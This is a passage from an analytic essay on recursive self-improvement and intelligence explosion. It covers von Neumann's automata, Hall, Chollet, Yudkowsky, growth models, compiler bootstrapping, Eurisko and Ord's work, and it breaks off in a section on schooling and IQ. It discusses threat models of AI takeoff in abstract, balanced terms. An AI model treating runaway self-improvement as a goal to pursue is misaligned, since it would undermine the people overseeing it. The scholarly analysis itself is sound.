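where the slope is how steeply the squared error rises as w rises. In this case it is 2 × (6 − 12) × 3 = −36. With a rate of 0.01, w goes up to 2.36, the estimate to 7.08, and the squared error falls to about 24. The rule involves no knowledge of flats or rent. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and a rule of much the same kind sets them. By the end of training the model can translate, summarise and write programs, none of which the rule can do. People disagree about whether to call this general intelligence, but it is certainly far more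 general than anything in the rule.

The obvious reply is that the model's general intelligence came from people, and training merely transferred it. Intelligent people designed the network, decided what would count as an error, and collected text that other intelligent people had written.

This argument is somewhat convincing for language models, because they learn largely by predicting human writing. It is less convincing for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) discusses this program in a response published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. AlphaGo Zero studied no human games, but after playing against itself for three days it was far better than any human player. Its makers can't have transferred a skill that they didn't have. This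 shows that a program can surpass its makers at one task, but AlphaGo Zero can only play Go. Evolution shows that general intelligence can arise without a maker, but neither case shows a program surpassing its makers in general intelligence.

The reply about intelligent people has a deeper problem. If their help counts, the prerequisite is met, because people already have general intelligence, and the series has its starting point. If their help doesn't count, because the sceptic wants to know what could happen without any intelligence at the beginning, then the relevant case is evolution, which did produce general intelligence. There is no circle in either case. The sceptic can fairly insist that the process isn't self-improvement until a machine takes over setting up the training. But whether a capable machine can do that is a question of sufficiency.

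### Von Neumann's threshold

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), the mathematician John von Neumann describes a machine that could build another machine as complicated as itself, even though experience suggests that this is impossible. A machine that makes screws, for example, is much more complicated than a screw.

Von Neumann imagines a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary parts float around in large numbers. Machine A can build whatever its instructions describe, and machine B can copy instructions. A control mechanism, C, makes A build the machine described, makes B copy the instructions, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. A, B and C together form a machine called D. If D is given instructions that describe D, it builds another D with the same instructions inside, which can then do the same.

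Von Neumann comments that "no vicious circle is involved" in giving a machine instructions for building itself. The instructions describe D, which is complete before anyone writes its description and doesn't change when the description is added. They need not describe themselves, because B copies them without following them, as a photocopier would. This avoids an endless regress in which the instructions have to describe a machine that contains those same instructions. He adds that the steps have a definite order in time and in logic, so they don't form a circle.

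Machine A can also build things larger and more complicated than itself. Von Neumann doesn't find this mysterious, because a more complicated machine will have longer instructions. Whoever writes those instructions supplies the extra complexity. If nobody writes new ones, any increase has to come from changes in the old ones, and he compares random changes to mutations. Most would be fatal. But if the instructions describe D together with an additional machine, F, a change in the description of F alters the machine's by-product and leaves its ability to reproduce intact. Such a line of machines could vary without dying out, as selection requires.

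Von Neumann concludes that automata below a minimum level of complexity can produce only simpler automata, while those above it can reproduce themselves or "even construct higher entities". In a later passage, which Yampolskiy quotes, von Neumann writes that above a critical size the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and capable than itself.

This fits Good's picture of a machine that is "good enough", but only partly supports it. Von Neumann outlines a proof that self-reproduction is possible. He is more tentative about the threshold of complexity and gives no figure for it. Complexity is also different from intelligence. A bacterium can reproduce, but we don't expect it to design a better bacterium. There may be a threshold for intelligence too, but we can't tell from von Neumann's work where it lies or whether people are above it.

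Yampolskiy agrees that nobody knows the minimum. He guesses that it is about human level but doesn't rule out something lower. He also raises the possibility that a system can never reach it. A squirrel isn't clever enough to understand a squirrel's brain, and a cleverer animal has a more complicated brain to understand. If the difficulty of understanding a system always grows faster than the system's ability to understand, no system will ever understand itself. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle. It would be a serious problem for a machine that had to understand itself completely before it could improve, but evolution and gradient descent produced improvements without understanding anything. A designer who relies on understanding might need to understand only one part at a time.

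### Hall on the bootstrap fallacy

Hall's discussion of the bootstrap fallacy is the fullest treatment of whether general intelligence is sufficient. He asks whether there is a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls such a level "universal", by analogy with Alan Turing's universal machine, which can carry out any computation that any other computing machine can, given the right program. A computer doesn't need much to be universal, and once it is, better hardware makes it faster but doesn't let it compute anything that was impossible in principle before. There may be a similar threshold for learning.

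Hall separates this from two other achievements. People might build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might build another, without either ever producing anything better. The other achievement is greater speed. He expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times faster and could take a college course in ten minutes. But a fast student may still reach a limit to what she can learn.

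He gives three arguments against universality. The first is that no known mind has the ability in question. Cats house-train their kittens, and chimpanzees learn many skills, but chimpanzees will never build an artificial chimpanzee mind, however long they work at it. People may have a ceiling too, since children pick up language on a fairly fixed schedule and adults settle into a stable understanding of the world.

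The part about chimpanzees shows convincingly that some ability to learn isn't enough, but the part about people is weaker because it is limited to single lifetimes. A person who stops learning at 40 may have run out of time, energy or interest rather than ability.

Hall's second argument is the record of failed programs. Self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field. John McCarthy, one of its organisers, proposed a program called the Advice Taker in 1958, but it never showed the general learning he had hoped for. Later programs either learned from experience only within an area their designers had defined, or were general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them. AM and Eurisko came closest to the goal, but they eventually stopped making progress too.

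Fifty years of failure is evidence, but mostly about the methods people tried and the computers they had, and some of it is out of date. In 2007 Hall reported that research on programs that write programs had largely disappeared, and he expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Programs that write programs are now common. That doesn't make them universal, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from what had failed by 2007.

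The third argument, which is more theoretical, is that every usable learner has limited generality. Any learner must prefer some explanations to others that fit the evidence equally well. If you see three dots in a row, you will probably expect a fourth to continue the line, although infinitely many curves pass through the same three dots. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias. A learner with a strong bias learns quickly when the bias suits the subject but may get stuck when it doesn't, while a learner with a weak bias learns too slowly to be useful.

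Chollet makes a similar point with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats chance when you average over all possible problems. MIRI's reply uses coins to show why this need not matter much. One forecaster always says that the chance of heads is 73%. She does perfectly with one particular coin and badly with most others. A second follows Laplace's rule of succession: after M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next toss is

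(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, she estimates the chance of heads at 151/227, or about 67%. This rule is also biased, since it misses the pattern in a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails, which a person would spot. But it works for any coin with a fixed chance of heads, and after a couple of hundred tosses it does about as well as the specialist on the 73% coin. Here, a much broader bias slows learning only a little. No learner does well in every conceivable world, but a learner only needs to cope with worlds that have some order, as ours does.

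Hall cites Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that would find any regularity in any data, in favour of universality. Computers can only approximate it, but he sees no barrier to ever better approximations. He admits that this is only suggestive, and knowing of no barrier doesn't tell us how to improve the approximations.

Hall gives more weight to human uniqueness. By his count, about 100,000 chimpanzees were left, as many as the humans born in around eight hours. Yet people and chimpanzees have almost the same genes. Neanderthals had brains 10% larger than ours, but by his account their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, though he warns that one of his sources on them is out of date. He thinks such a large difference in results implies a difference in kind, and that an unlimited ability to learn would explain it.

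It would, but so would a limited ability that crossed some threshold. Water behaves very differently at 100 degrees than at 99, yet an open pan of boiling water doesn't get any hotter.

Hall finds the scientific community the most compelling case. An individual scientist has a slow memory, grows old and dies, but science as a whole keeps going, and it has repeatedly replaced its basic assumptions, including some that people seem to be born with, such as that the ground stays still. He sees no upper bound on what it can learn. If engineers could build one machine with human-level intelligence, they could build many and have them work as a scientific community. He concludes that universality is possible after all, and that humanity has it collectively.

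Hall suspects that the average individual falls just short. He says that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, which he says agrees with scientists and engineers being about 1% of the population. These figures are shaky, because he takes the first from a web page about IQ scores, and on the usual scale fewer than half of 1% of people score that high. He concedes in a footnote that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. His better reason is that even a brilliant person can get stuck. He wonders whether someone with unlimited time and memory might still become set in her ways and never abandon a mistaken theory. A community can escape because its members have different biases. Most geologists opposed Alfred Wegener when he proposed continental drift, but it was enough that one person pursued the idea and others could take it up later.

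Hall infers that an AI of average human ability wouldn't start an unlimited process. That would take a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would come more slowly than some people feared. The inference from science has a gap, because the fact that scientists are still learning shows only that they haven't reached a limit yet. A community can also keep adding to its knowledge without getting better at learning. Still, Hall gives good reason to think that the general intelligence of one ordinary adult isn't enough.

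### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Chollet drew a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar starting point in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He thinks intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, including books, computers and other external tools, and he rejects the idea that a "brain in jar" could grow more intelligent whatever its surroundings. In the interview clip *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he objects that the notion of an intelligence explosion relies on an unstated definition of intelligence.

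He therefore expects civilisation as a whole, rather than any individual, to create superhuman AI. In the passages that MIRI reproduces, he asks whether those AIs could develop AI greater than themselves and answers, "No, no more than any of us can." He thinks they would contribute to civilisation, which would go on improving AI as before. He adds that if brains were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving the great outstanding problems, and they aren't.

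Yudkowsky thinks that to be valid, this argument needs a premise something like "no single agent can get much further with a problem than civilisation has." Chess and Go are counterexamples. People studied Go for centuries, wrote books about it and trained one another from childhood, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed them all in three days. If designing AI is different, Chollet needs to explain why.

Chollet could answer that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and get a definite result from each, while designing a mind has no comparable rules or test of success. He could add that a company's research team built AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed civilisation's accumulated skill at Go but didn't design its own successor. Yudkowsky replies to the first point that he sees no sharp line between Go and more general problems, only broader and broader classes of problem.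 He grants that one could argue against this, and he doesn't claim to have proved that an intelligence explosion will happen.

Yudkowsky has a stronger reply to the point about exceptional people. The smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer that no human could. Differences between people are small compared with the possible differences between minds. If a complex new ability required ten genetic parts, each of which half the population had, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Yudkowsky concludes that such abilities must be nearly universal in a species, and that even Albert Einstein had much the same mental equipment as everyone else. If so, we can infer little from the lack of runaway geniuses about a machine with a brain a hundred times larger or a million times faster.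 This removes a piece of evidence against such machines, but it doesn't show that they would succeed.

Yudkowsky also questions whether many brains together are much more capable than one. In a game known as *Kasparov versus the World*, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online, led by four strong players. People communicate slowly, so a thousand of them are much less than a thousand times as effective as one. But chess may be a game in which the best single judgement matters most, whereas science benefits from many people trying different things, as Hall argues.

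Chollet and Hall agree that it takes a community to produce general intelligence, but they differ over whether a machine could be one. Unlike a person, a program can run as many copies of itself as the available computers allow and divide the work among them. Yudkowsky remarks that it matters little from outside whether we call such a system one agent or a hundred. If he is right, Chollet's observation about individual people may be correct without limiting machines. But identical copies would share the same mistakes, so they might lack the variety of opinion that makes Hall's community work.

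### Four cases

The table sorts four real cases by whether the producer had general intelligence and whether it produced something clearly more general than what existed before.

| | Improvement achieved | Improvement not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **General intelligence present** | The engineers who built GPT-4, which could do many more kinds of task than GPT-2 | The AI researchers who tried from 1956 to 2007 to build a program that learned as generally as people do |
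| **General intelligence absent** | Evolution, which led from single-celled organisms to people | Genetic programming, which imitates evolution in software and which, as Hall reported in 2007, had hit a ceiling on complexity |

General intelligence isn't necessary to produce general intelligence, since evolution did it without any, and it isn't sufficient either, since intelligent researchers have tried and failed. The two cases in each row are also fairly similar. GPT-4's engineers were presumably no more intelligent than McCarthy and his colleagues, but they had much faster computers, far more data, and sixty years of other people's results to work from.

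## When one improvement makes the next one easier

A series of machines can begin without any circularity and still soon stop making noticeable progress. Suppose a program makes itself much better at programming, its successor makes an improvement half as large, and each later improvement is half the size of the previous one. Each machine helps produce a better one, but the differences soon become too small to notice. How far such a series goes depends on the size of each improvement relative to the one before.

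### The arithmetic of gain

The gain, r, is the size of one round's improvement divided by the size of the previous round's. Suppose ability starts at 100 and the first improvement is 10. If r is 0.5, the later improvements are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. They never stop, but all the improvements, including the first, total only 20, so ability levels off at 120. If r is 1, every round adds another 10, so ability reaches 200 after ten rounds and 1,100 after a hundred. If r stays above 1, the improvements keep growing, and ability increases without limit.

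When r is constant and below 1, the improvements add up to

first improvement / (1 − r).

With r at 0.9 the ability levels off at 200, and with r at 0.99 it levels off at 1,100. The level it reaches depends on how much smaller each improvement is than the last, so a sceptic who shows only that the improvements shrink hasn't yet shown that the ability levels off near its starting point.

Chalmers's proportionality thesis asks for more than r = 1. A machine that adds 10 points every round gains 10% at first but only about 9% the next time, and the percentage keeps falling. In the earlier series of machines that satisfied the thesis, each 10% better than the last, r was 1.1. Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail. Perhaps, beyond a certain point, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiplying these increases gives

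1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

The series levels off at about 1.21 times its starting value. This is slightly more than the 120 in the earlier example because each percentage applies to a total that has already grown.

In the first nuclear reactor, a small difference in gain had a large effect. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the reactor to introduce its subject, but cautions that this isn't an argument by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. Each time, the neutron level rose and then steadied, because each neutron led on average to less than one new neutron. When they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, the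 average reached 1.0006. The level then doubled every two minutes, about fourteen times in all, until they shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

### The growth equation

Many models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous rather than counting rounds. A common form is

dI/dt = k · I^p.

Here I is the level of intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent p describes how much the present level affects the speed of improvement. If p is 0, intelligence doesn't affect the speed, and if p is 1, a system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast.

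The table shows what happens to a system that starts at 100 and initially improves by 10 points a year.

| p | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 173 | 458 |
| 0 | 200 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 225 | 3,600 |
| 1 | 272 | 2.2 million |
| 2 | infinite | – |

At p = 1 growth is exponential, which corresponds to Chalmers's thesis. Below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and the percentage gained each year falls. Above 1, the curve approaches a vertical asymptote, a date by which the level would exceed any finite number. When p is 2, the system in the table reaches 200 after five years, 1,000 after nine, and infinity at the end of the tenth.

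Even with p at −1, where more intelligence makes improvement slower, the level never stops rising. No value of p makes it level off at 120 or any other height. So diminishing returns don't by themselves imply a ceiling. A ceiling has to be added to the equation, usually by subtracting a term that is negligible at first and grows until it cancels further improvement. The ceiling might come from the laws of physics, a shortage of computers or data, or some limitation in the machine that started the series.

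Modellers use curves that reach infinity because they may fit well for a while before something intervenes, not to forecast an infinite level. Using one still means making a very strong claim. In a Bostrom model that Thorstad cites as an example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

### A unit for intelligence

Calculating r requires a scale on which a step from 100 to 110 is as large as a step from 110 to 120. The growth equation also requires a true zero, because it describes what happens when intelligence doubles. Height has both properties, but finishing positions in a race have neither, since the winner may be a second or ten minutes ahead of the runner-up.

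An IQ score only ranks a person against a norm group, like a finishing position in a race. About 2% of people score above 130, but the scores don't measure how much more intelligent a person who scores 130 is than one who scores 115. Nor is a person who scores 140 twice as intelligent as one who scores 70.

This causes trouble for a familiar picture of an intelligence explosion as a series of rising IQs. For example, a machine with an IQ of 300 might design one with an IQ of 325, which designs one with 337.5, and so on, with each step half the size of the last. The series has a gain of 0.5 and levels off at 350. But on the usual scale, only about one person in 10^40 would have an IQ of 300, and only around 10^11 people have ever lived. No norm group could be large enough to give such a score a meaning, so nobody could check whether the step from 300 to 325 was twice the size of the next one.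 The shrinking steps and the plateau both come from the numbers chosen for the example.

Better measures than IQ don't entirely remove the difficulty. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord points to Elo ratings, which rank players of chess and Go. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on a player's odds of winning, and 400 extra points multiply those odds by ten. Suppose a chess program goes from 2000 to 2400 to 2800. The two improvements are equal in Elo points, so r is 1. But the same program's odds against an opponent rated 2000 go from 1 to 10 to 100, so on that scale the improvements are 9 and 90, and r is 10.

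Ord points out that if a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, its logarithm does too, so people who disagree about which of these two scales to use can still agree about whether there is a vertical asymptote. This doesn't hold for every pair of scales. A machine might improve from one failure in a hundred tasks to one in a thousand, and eventually to none. Its average time between failures would then be infinite, but its accuracy would be only 100%. Ord sees a similar risk in the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This measures how long a task a system can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be slow to learn anything else.

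### A compiler that compiles itself

Some programs have an obvious unit, because we can time them. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a computer can run. It is itself a program, so it can translate its own code. Chiang uses this example in his essay comparing the intelligence explosion with Anselm's argument. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, an online reply, calls it "quite a good analogy" but disputes the conclusion he draws from it.

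Suppose programmers have an old compiler that produces slow programs, and they write the code for a new one that produces fast programs.

1. The old compiler translates the new compiler's code. The result, A, produces fast programs, but A itself is slow because the old compiler made it. It takes ten minutes to translate the new compiler's code.
2. A translates that code. The result, B, does everything A does, but B is also one of the fast programs that A produces. It takes four minutes to do the same job.
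3. B translates the same code again. The result, C, is identical to B and also takes four minutes.

Recompiling the compiler with itself speeds it up once, and after that reproduces it exactly. GCC, a widely used compiler, is built this way. According to its documentation page *Makefile Targets*, a standard build produces the compiler three times, each time using the previous result, and the last two versions should be identical. The builder can compare them to check that the compiler works properly, since a difference would be a sign of a fault.

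A and B come from the same code, so they follow the same translation rules. B follows them faster, but no step in the process writes better rules, so the improvement stops. The first improvement was six minutes and the second was zero, so r is 0.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* compares a compiler that optimises itself to someone who buys a single bond and never reinvests the interest. The bond earns interest, but the investment doesn't grow. Similarly, the compiler becomes faster, but the extra speed isn't used for anything that would make it faster still. By contrast, if you put $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvest four-fifths of the interest, your money grows by 4% a year and more than doubles in twenty years.

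An AI system might be able to use one improvement to help make the next. As noted in the online reply to Chiang, a machine-learning model, unlike a compiler, can use as much computing power as people can give it. If an AI researcher ran twice as fast, it could try twice as many ideas for the next version. Engineers could also have compiler B use the six minutes it saved to search for better translations. It might find some, but unless it could also improve how it searches, it would probably find fewer each time. The compiler example shows that a program can work on itself without getting steadily better, but it is much weaker evidence about programs that can change their own rules.

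### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built two programs that came closer to this. The earlier one, AM, explored mathematics using a large stock of heuristics, or rules of thumb. It used some to find promising topics, experiments and definitions, and others to assess how useful or interesting the results were. AM added its discoveries to its vocabulary of concepts and could then build on them, so one discovery helped with the next. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that when AM appeared in 1976 it seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

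In *EURISKO*, Lenat attributes AM's failure to its inability to discover new heuristics. As AM moved into new fields, it needed powerful heuristics suited to them, but it had only the ones he had given it. Its growing vocabulary improved its task ability, while its heuristics, which made up most of its improving ability, did not change.

One apparent remedy was to add the study of heuristics to the fields that AM explored. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that this had once seemed straightforward. A program that discovered heuristics could use them to discover better ones, which is the kind of reinvestment that the compiler lacks. Eurisko, Lenat's next program, worked on heuristics as well as ordinary concepts.

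Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. The journalist George Johnson reports that Eurisko easily won the 1981 tournament and became the top-ranked player in the United States. It had designed its fleet on principles it discovered itself, "with some help" from Lenat. This was impressive for 1981, but a tournament measures task ability, so the win doesn't show whether each new heuristic made the next one easier to find. Hall reports that Eurisko eventually stopped making progress.

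We also don't know how much of Eurisko's work Lenat did himself. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a forum post, reports no known reproduction of the results and asks whether Eurisko might have been a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually responding to unintended cues from the people watching him. If Lenat was choosing which of Eurisko's ideas to pursue, the program may have stalled when he ran out of good suggestions. That is a guess, but it fits the record about as well as Lenat's own explanation. On either account the gain fell below 1, but two programs from the early years of AI aren't enough to show whether it always will.

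### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky asks how much intelligence a machine gains when it uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He calls this general question "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and sets out three possible answers, which he regards as points on a spectrum.

He calls the most pessimistic case a fizzle. For many problems in computer science, each equal step in performance requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor, so the return on w units of work grows only as log(w). If a machine puts in a million units of work, it gets back about 20, the base-2 logarithm of a million. If it adds these 20 units to its original million and tries again, its return rises by only about 0.00003.

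On the middle view, which he calls combustion, reinvestment yields slightly more than goes into it. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, and it contains many clever people who reinvest what they discover. Replacing some of them with machines would gradually raise the growth rate, but no single machine would matter much compared with several billion people.

Yudkowsky argues for an intelligence explosion. People have reinvested the benefits of farming, science and computers in almost everything except their own brains. They couldn't make their brains bigger, speed up their neurons or change the basic procedures those neurons carry out, whereas a machine could do the equivalent of all three. He also points out that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it did to get from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*. If greater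 intelligence were exponentially harder to produce, one might expect the later step to have taken much longer.

He admits that this evolutionary comparison is "incredibly oversimplified". It also concerns how hard it was for natural selection to raise intelligence, since our ancestors weren't designing their descendants' brains. The comparison is evidence against intelligence getting drastically harder to increase, but a high gain would also require the increase to make the designer better at designing. As for the brain, we don't know how much improvement this new way of reinvesting yields.

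Thorstad expects the returns to fall, because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where you catch the careless fish in the shallows first and later spend hours waiting for the cautious ones at the bottom. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars that companies spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

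Machines might be better researchers, and Thorstad grants that they would cope more easily with the quantity of existing knowledge. But he thinks easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problem, however capable the researcher.

He adds that one slow component can hold up everything else. Eliminating nine-tenths of the time a process takes would make it only ten times faster. Yudkowsky's partial answer is that an intelligent agent tries to get round obstacles, whereas a heap of uranium doesn't push the absorbing rod back out. The agent may succeed, but its workaround could also be slow. A machine short of chips can look for more efficient software, but if it needs a new factory, somebody still has to build one.

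### Whether falling productivity means a fizzle

Thorstad's figures show that research gets harder, but a self-improving system would also bring more researchers to it. We can compare the two effects using an equation from the economist Charles Jones, which Ord discusses:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 to allow for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers rarely discover twice as much. The exponent β is above 0, which makes further progress harder as A rises, as in Thorstad's pond.

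With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential. But suppose that the researchers are programs and A is how efficiently they run. A machine twice as efficient can run twice as many of them on the same computers, so L rises in step with A. The equation then has the form of the earlier one, with

p = 1 + λ − β.

So p is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Thorstad gives good evidence that β is above zero, but the kind of fizzle he predicts would require β to exceed λ.

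His chip figures allow a rough estimate. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which multiplies it by about three million from 1971 to 2014. Keeping up that pace required research effort to rise about eighteenfold. For the growth rate to stay constant in Jones's equation, 18^λ must equal 3,000,000^β, so β is about a fifth of λ and p is above 1. The returns to chip research seem to diminish sharply, but they would still support explosive growth if the better chips had been doing the research.

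The chips weren't doing the research, and this estimate is generous. It assumes that the number of capable researchers grows in proportion to the number of transistors. It also ignores the money and factories that the industry needed, and it relies on one of the most successful technologies in history. Drug research would look much worse, because its productivity fell more than fortyfold and new drugs don't discover further drugs. Since A stands for efficiency in this model, the explosion is in the amount of research labour, which means more researchers of the same ability rather than a more intelligent one.

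Thorstad also argues directly about ability, pointing out that in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The games are weak evidence because their ratings are Elo scores, and linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. The other examples don't have this problem. Thorstad invites opponents to produce a measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a reasonable candidate, since Ord says it has grown at least that fast in recent years. But Thorstad would also want to know whether a system with twice the time horizon is twice as good at designing AI, and we can't learn that from the horizon alone.

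### How long each round takes

Gain alone does not determine how fast a process grows. In Fermi's pile, a small fraction of the neutrons came out late, from the slow breakdown of fragments of split atoms. If the pile had not relied on these late neutrons, the same multiplication of 1.0006 would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second rather than every two minutes, because each generation of neutrons would have followed the last much sooner.

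In his August 2026 paper, Ord argues that models of an intelligence explosion have neglected this generation time. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so that each tiny increase immediately speeds up the next. Real improvements come in rounds, because people or AI systems have to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to its successor.

This changes the result drastically. The system with p = 2 starts at 100 and reaches infinity after ten years. If each round instead lasts a year, so that the system's new level affects its progress only from the following year, it reaches about 613 after ten years. It will go on to grow faster than any exponential, but it will never reach infinity, because by any given date it has completed only a finite number of rounds, each of which added a finite amount.

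Growth approaches a vertical asymptote only if the time per round shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Ord gives an example from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in which computers design their own successors and double in speed every round. The first round takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and so on, so all the rounds are over within four years. The times can shrink more slowly than this and still add up to a finite total. They do if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, but not if it takes 1/n years.

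If the rounds get short fast enough, the size of each improvement hardly matters. Ord proves that there is an asymptote exactly when the times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Even improvements of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough, because their sum eventually passes any number. But if the nth round took 1/n years, a system could multiply its ability by an ever larger factor each round and never reach an asymptote, because the total time would be infinite.

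It seems very unlikely that rounds of improvement could keep getting shorter indefinitely. Ord says a round takes decades for a new way of manufacturing chips, months for better training of a large model, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. The quickest rounds improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of useful changes. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as machines took over the research, settle into a much faster exponential once rounds couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off.

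This doesn't rule out rapid progress. If machines made AI research ten times faster, with no change in the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take one year. A few years of measurements can't settle whether growth is heading for an asymptote, because that depends on how the rounds continue. We therefore can't infer an explosion from a run of rapid progress, or rule one out because progress has recently slowed.

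### Measuring gain by work

An improvement can be measured by how much work it took rather than by how large it is. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper published in October, uses this idea to define positive recursive gain. A round of improvement has positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions. First, the old system must have helped produce the new one, so that changing some part of the old system would have changed how the new one came about. Second, the new system must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than the old one would need, or a larger one with the same work and information.

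A further improvement here means an improvement on whichever system is making it. This matters because a fixed target can get easier to reach while further progress gets harder. A climber 100 metres below a summit has less left to climb than one 500 metres below, but the last 100 metres may be the steepest.

Sunehag counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if positive recursive gain continues from one generation to the next, with improvements judged the same way throughout. A helped produce B, and B works faster, but the compiler fails this test because B can't improve itself any further, let alone make a comparable improvement with less work.

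A program that searches a disorderly catalogue can make its own later searches easier, at least for a while. As it looks for an entry, it sorts the others into groups and keeps those groups, so its next search starts from a smaller group and takes fewer steps. If someone undoes the sorting from one search, the next search loses that advantage. But improvements of a fixed size can't keep getting easier forever. If the first improvement takes 1,000 steps and each later one takes at least one step fewer, the work falls to a single step after at most 999 reductions. To keep going, the program must attempt larger improvements or use more information.

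Sunehag's definition is stricter than r about what counts as making the next improvement easier, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of units, because someone still has to decide which improvements are comparable. It does separate the amount of work from calendar time, which matters for Thorstad's figures. Suppose one improvement to an AI system takes 1,000 hours of human work, and the next takes 500 hours but ten times as much computing. If people are the bottleneck and computers are plentiful, the second improvement arrives sooner, even though it was ten times harder as measured by computing.

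## What education does to human intelligence

Schooling may make pupils more intelligent, so that they find every unfamiliar subject a little easier. Or it may teach them to read, do long division and find Norway on a map, but leave them otherwise much the same. In the first case, education is an example of general intelligence increasing general intelligence. In the second, it is an example of general intelligence increasing task ability, which hardly anyone disputes.

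Schooling does raise IQ scores, and the evidence for this is unusually good. It is much harder to say what the extra points mean.

### How a score can rise without *g* rising

The psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into two parts. Crystallized ability is the use of acquired knowledge and skill, and a vocabulary test is a typical measure of it. Fluid ability is reasoning on unfamiliar problems, where knowing a lot shouldn't help much. A test of fluid ability might show a flat piece of metal with dotted lines and ask which solid object it would make when folded.

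Schools mostly aim to teach crystallized ability, but *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* gives reasons why schooling might improve other abilities too. Knowledge can supply better strategies for remembering and reasoning, and school may exercise those abilities more than a job or unemployment would.

An IQ score combines both kinds of ability, so it can rise when only one of them has improved. Imagine an IQ test made up of ten shorter tests, any two of which correlate at 0.4. A year of school raises a boy's vocabulary and arithmetic scores by half a standard deviation each but doesn't improve his scores on the other eight tests, which measure skills such as spotting patterns and remembering digits. His overall IQ rises by about two points, so he looks slightly more intelligent all round even though he improved on only two tests.

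If schooling raised *g*, scores should improve on all ten tests, and improve most on those with high *g* loadings, meaning the tests that correlate most strongly with the common factor. (Since *g* is a pattern of differences between people, "raising *g*" is shorthand for strengthening some common cause of the pattern, if there is one.) Researchers have to look at the separate tests to tell the two cases apart.

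### Abler children stay in school longer

People with more schooling have higher IQs, but this would be true even if education had no effect on intelligence, because children who do well on intelligence tests tend to stay in education longer. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) found a correlation of 0.42 between IQ at age 11 and total years of education in a group of about a thousand Scots.

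The ideal experiment would use a lottery to keep some children out of school, but nobody will run it. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) instead combines the results of 28 studies that come close to such an experiment, with over 600,000 participants. The studies deal with the lack of random assignment in three ways.

| Design | Who is compared | Average age when tested | IQ points per extra year |
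|---|---|---|---|
| Control for earlier IQ | People with the same early test score who went on to have different amounts of schooling | 63 | 1.2 |
| Change of policy | People whom a new law kept in school longer, and people it came too late for | 48 | 2.1 |
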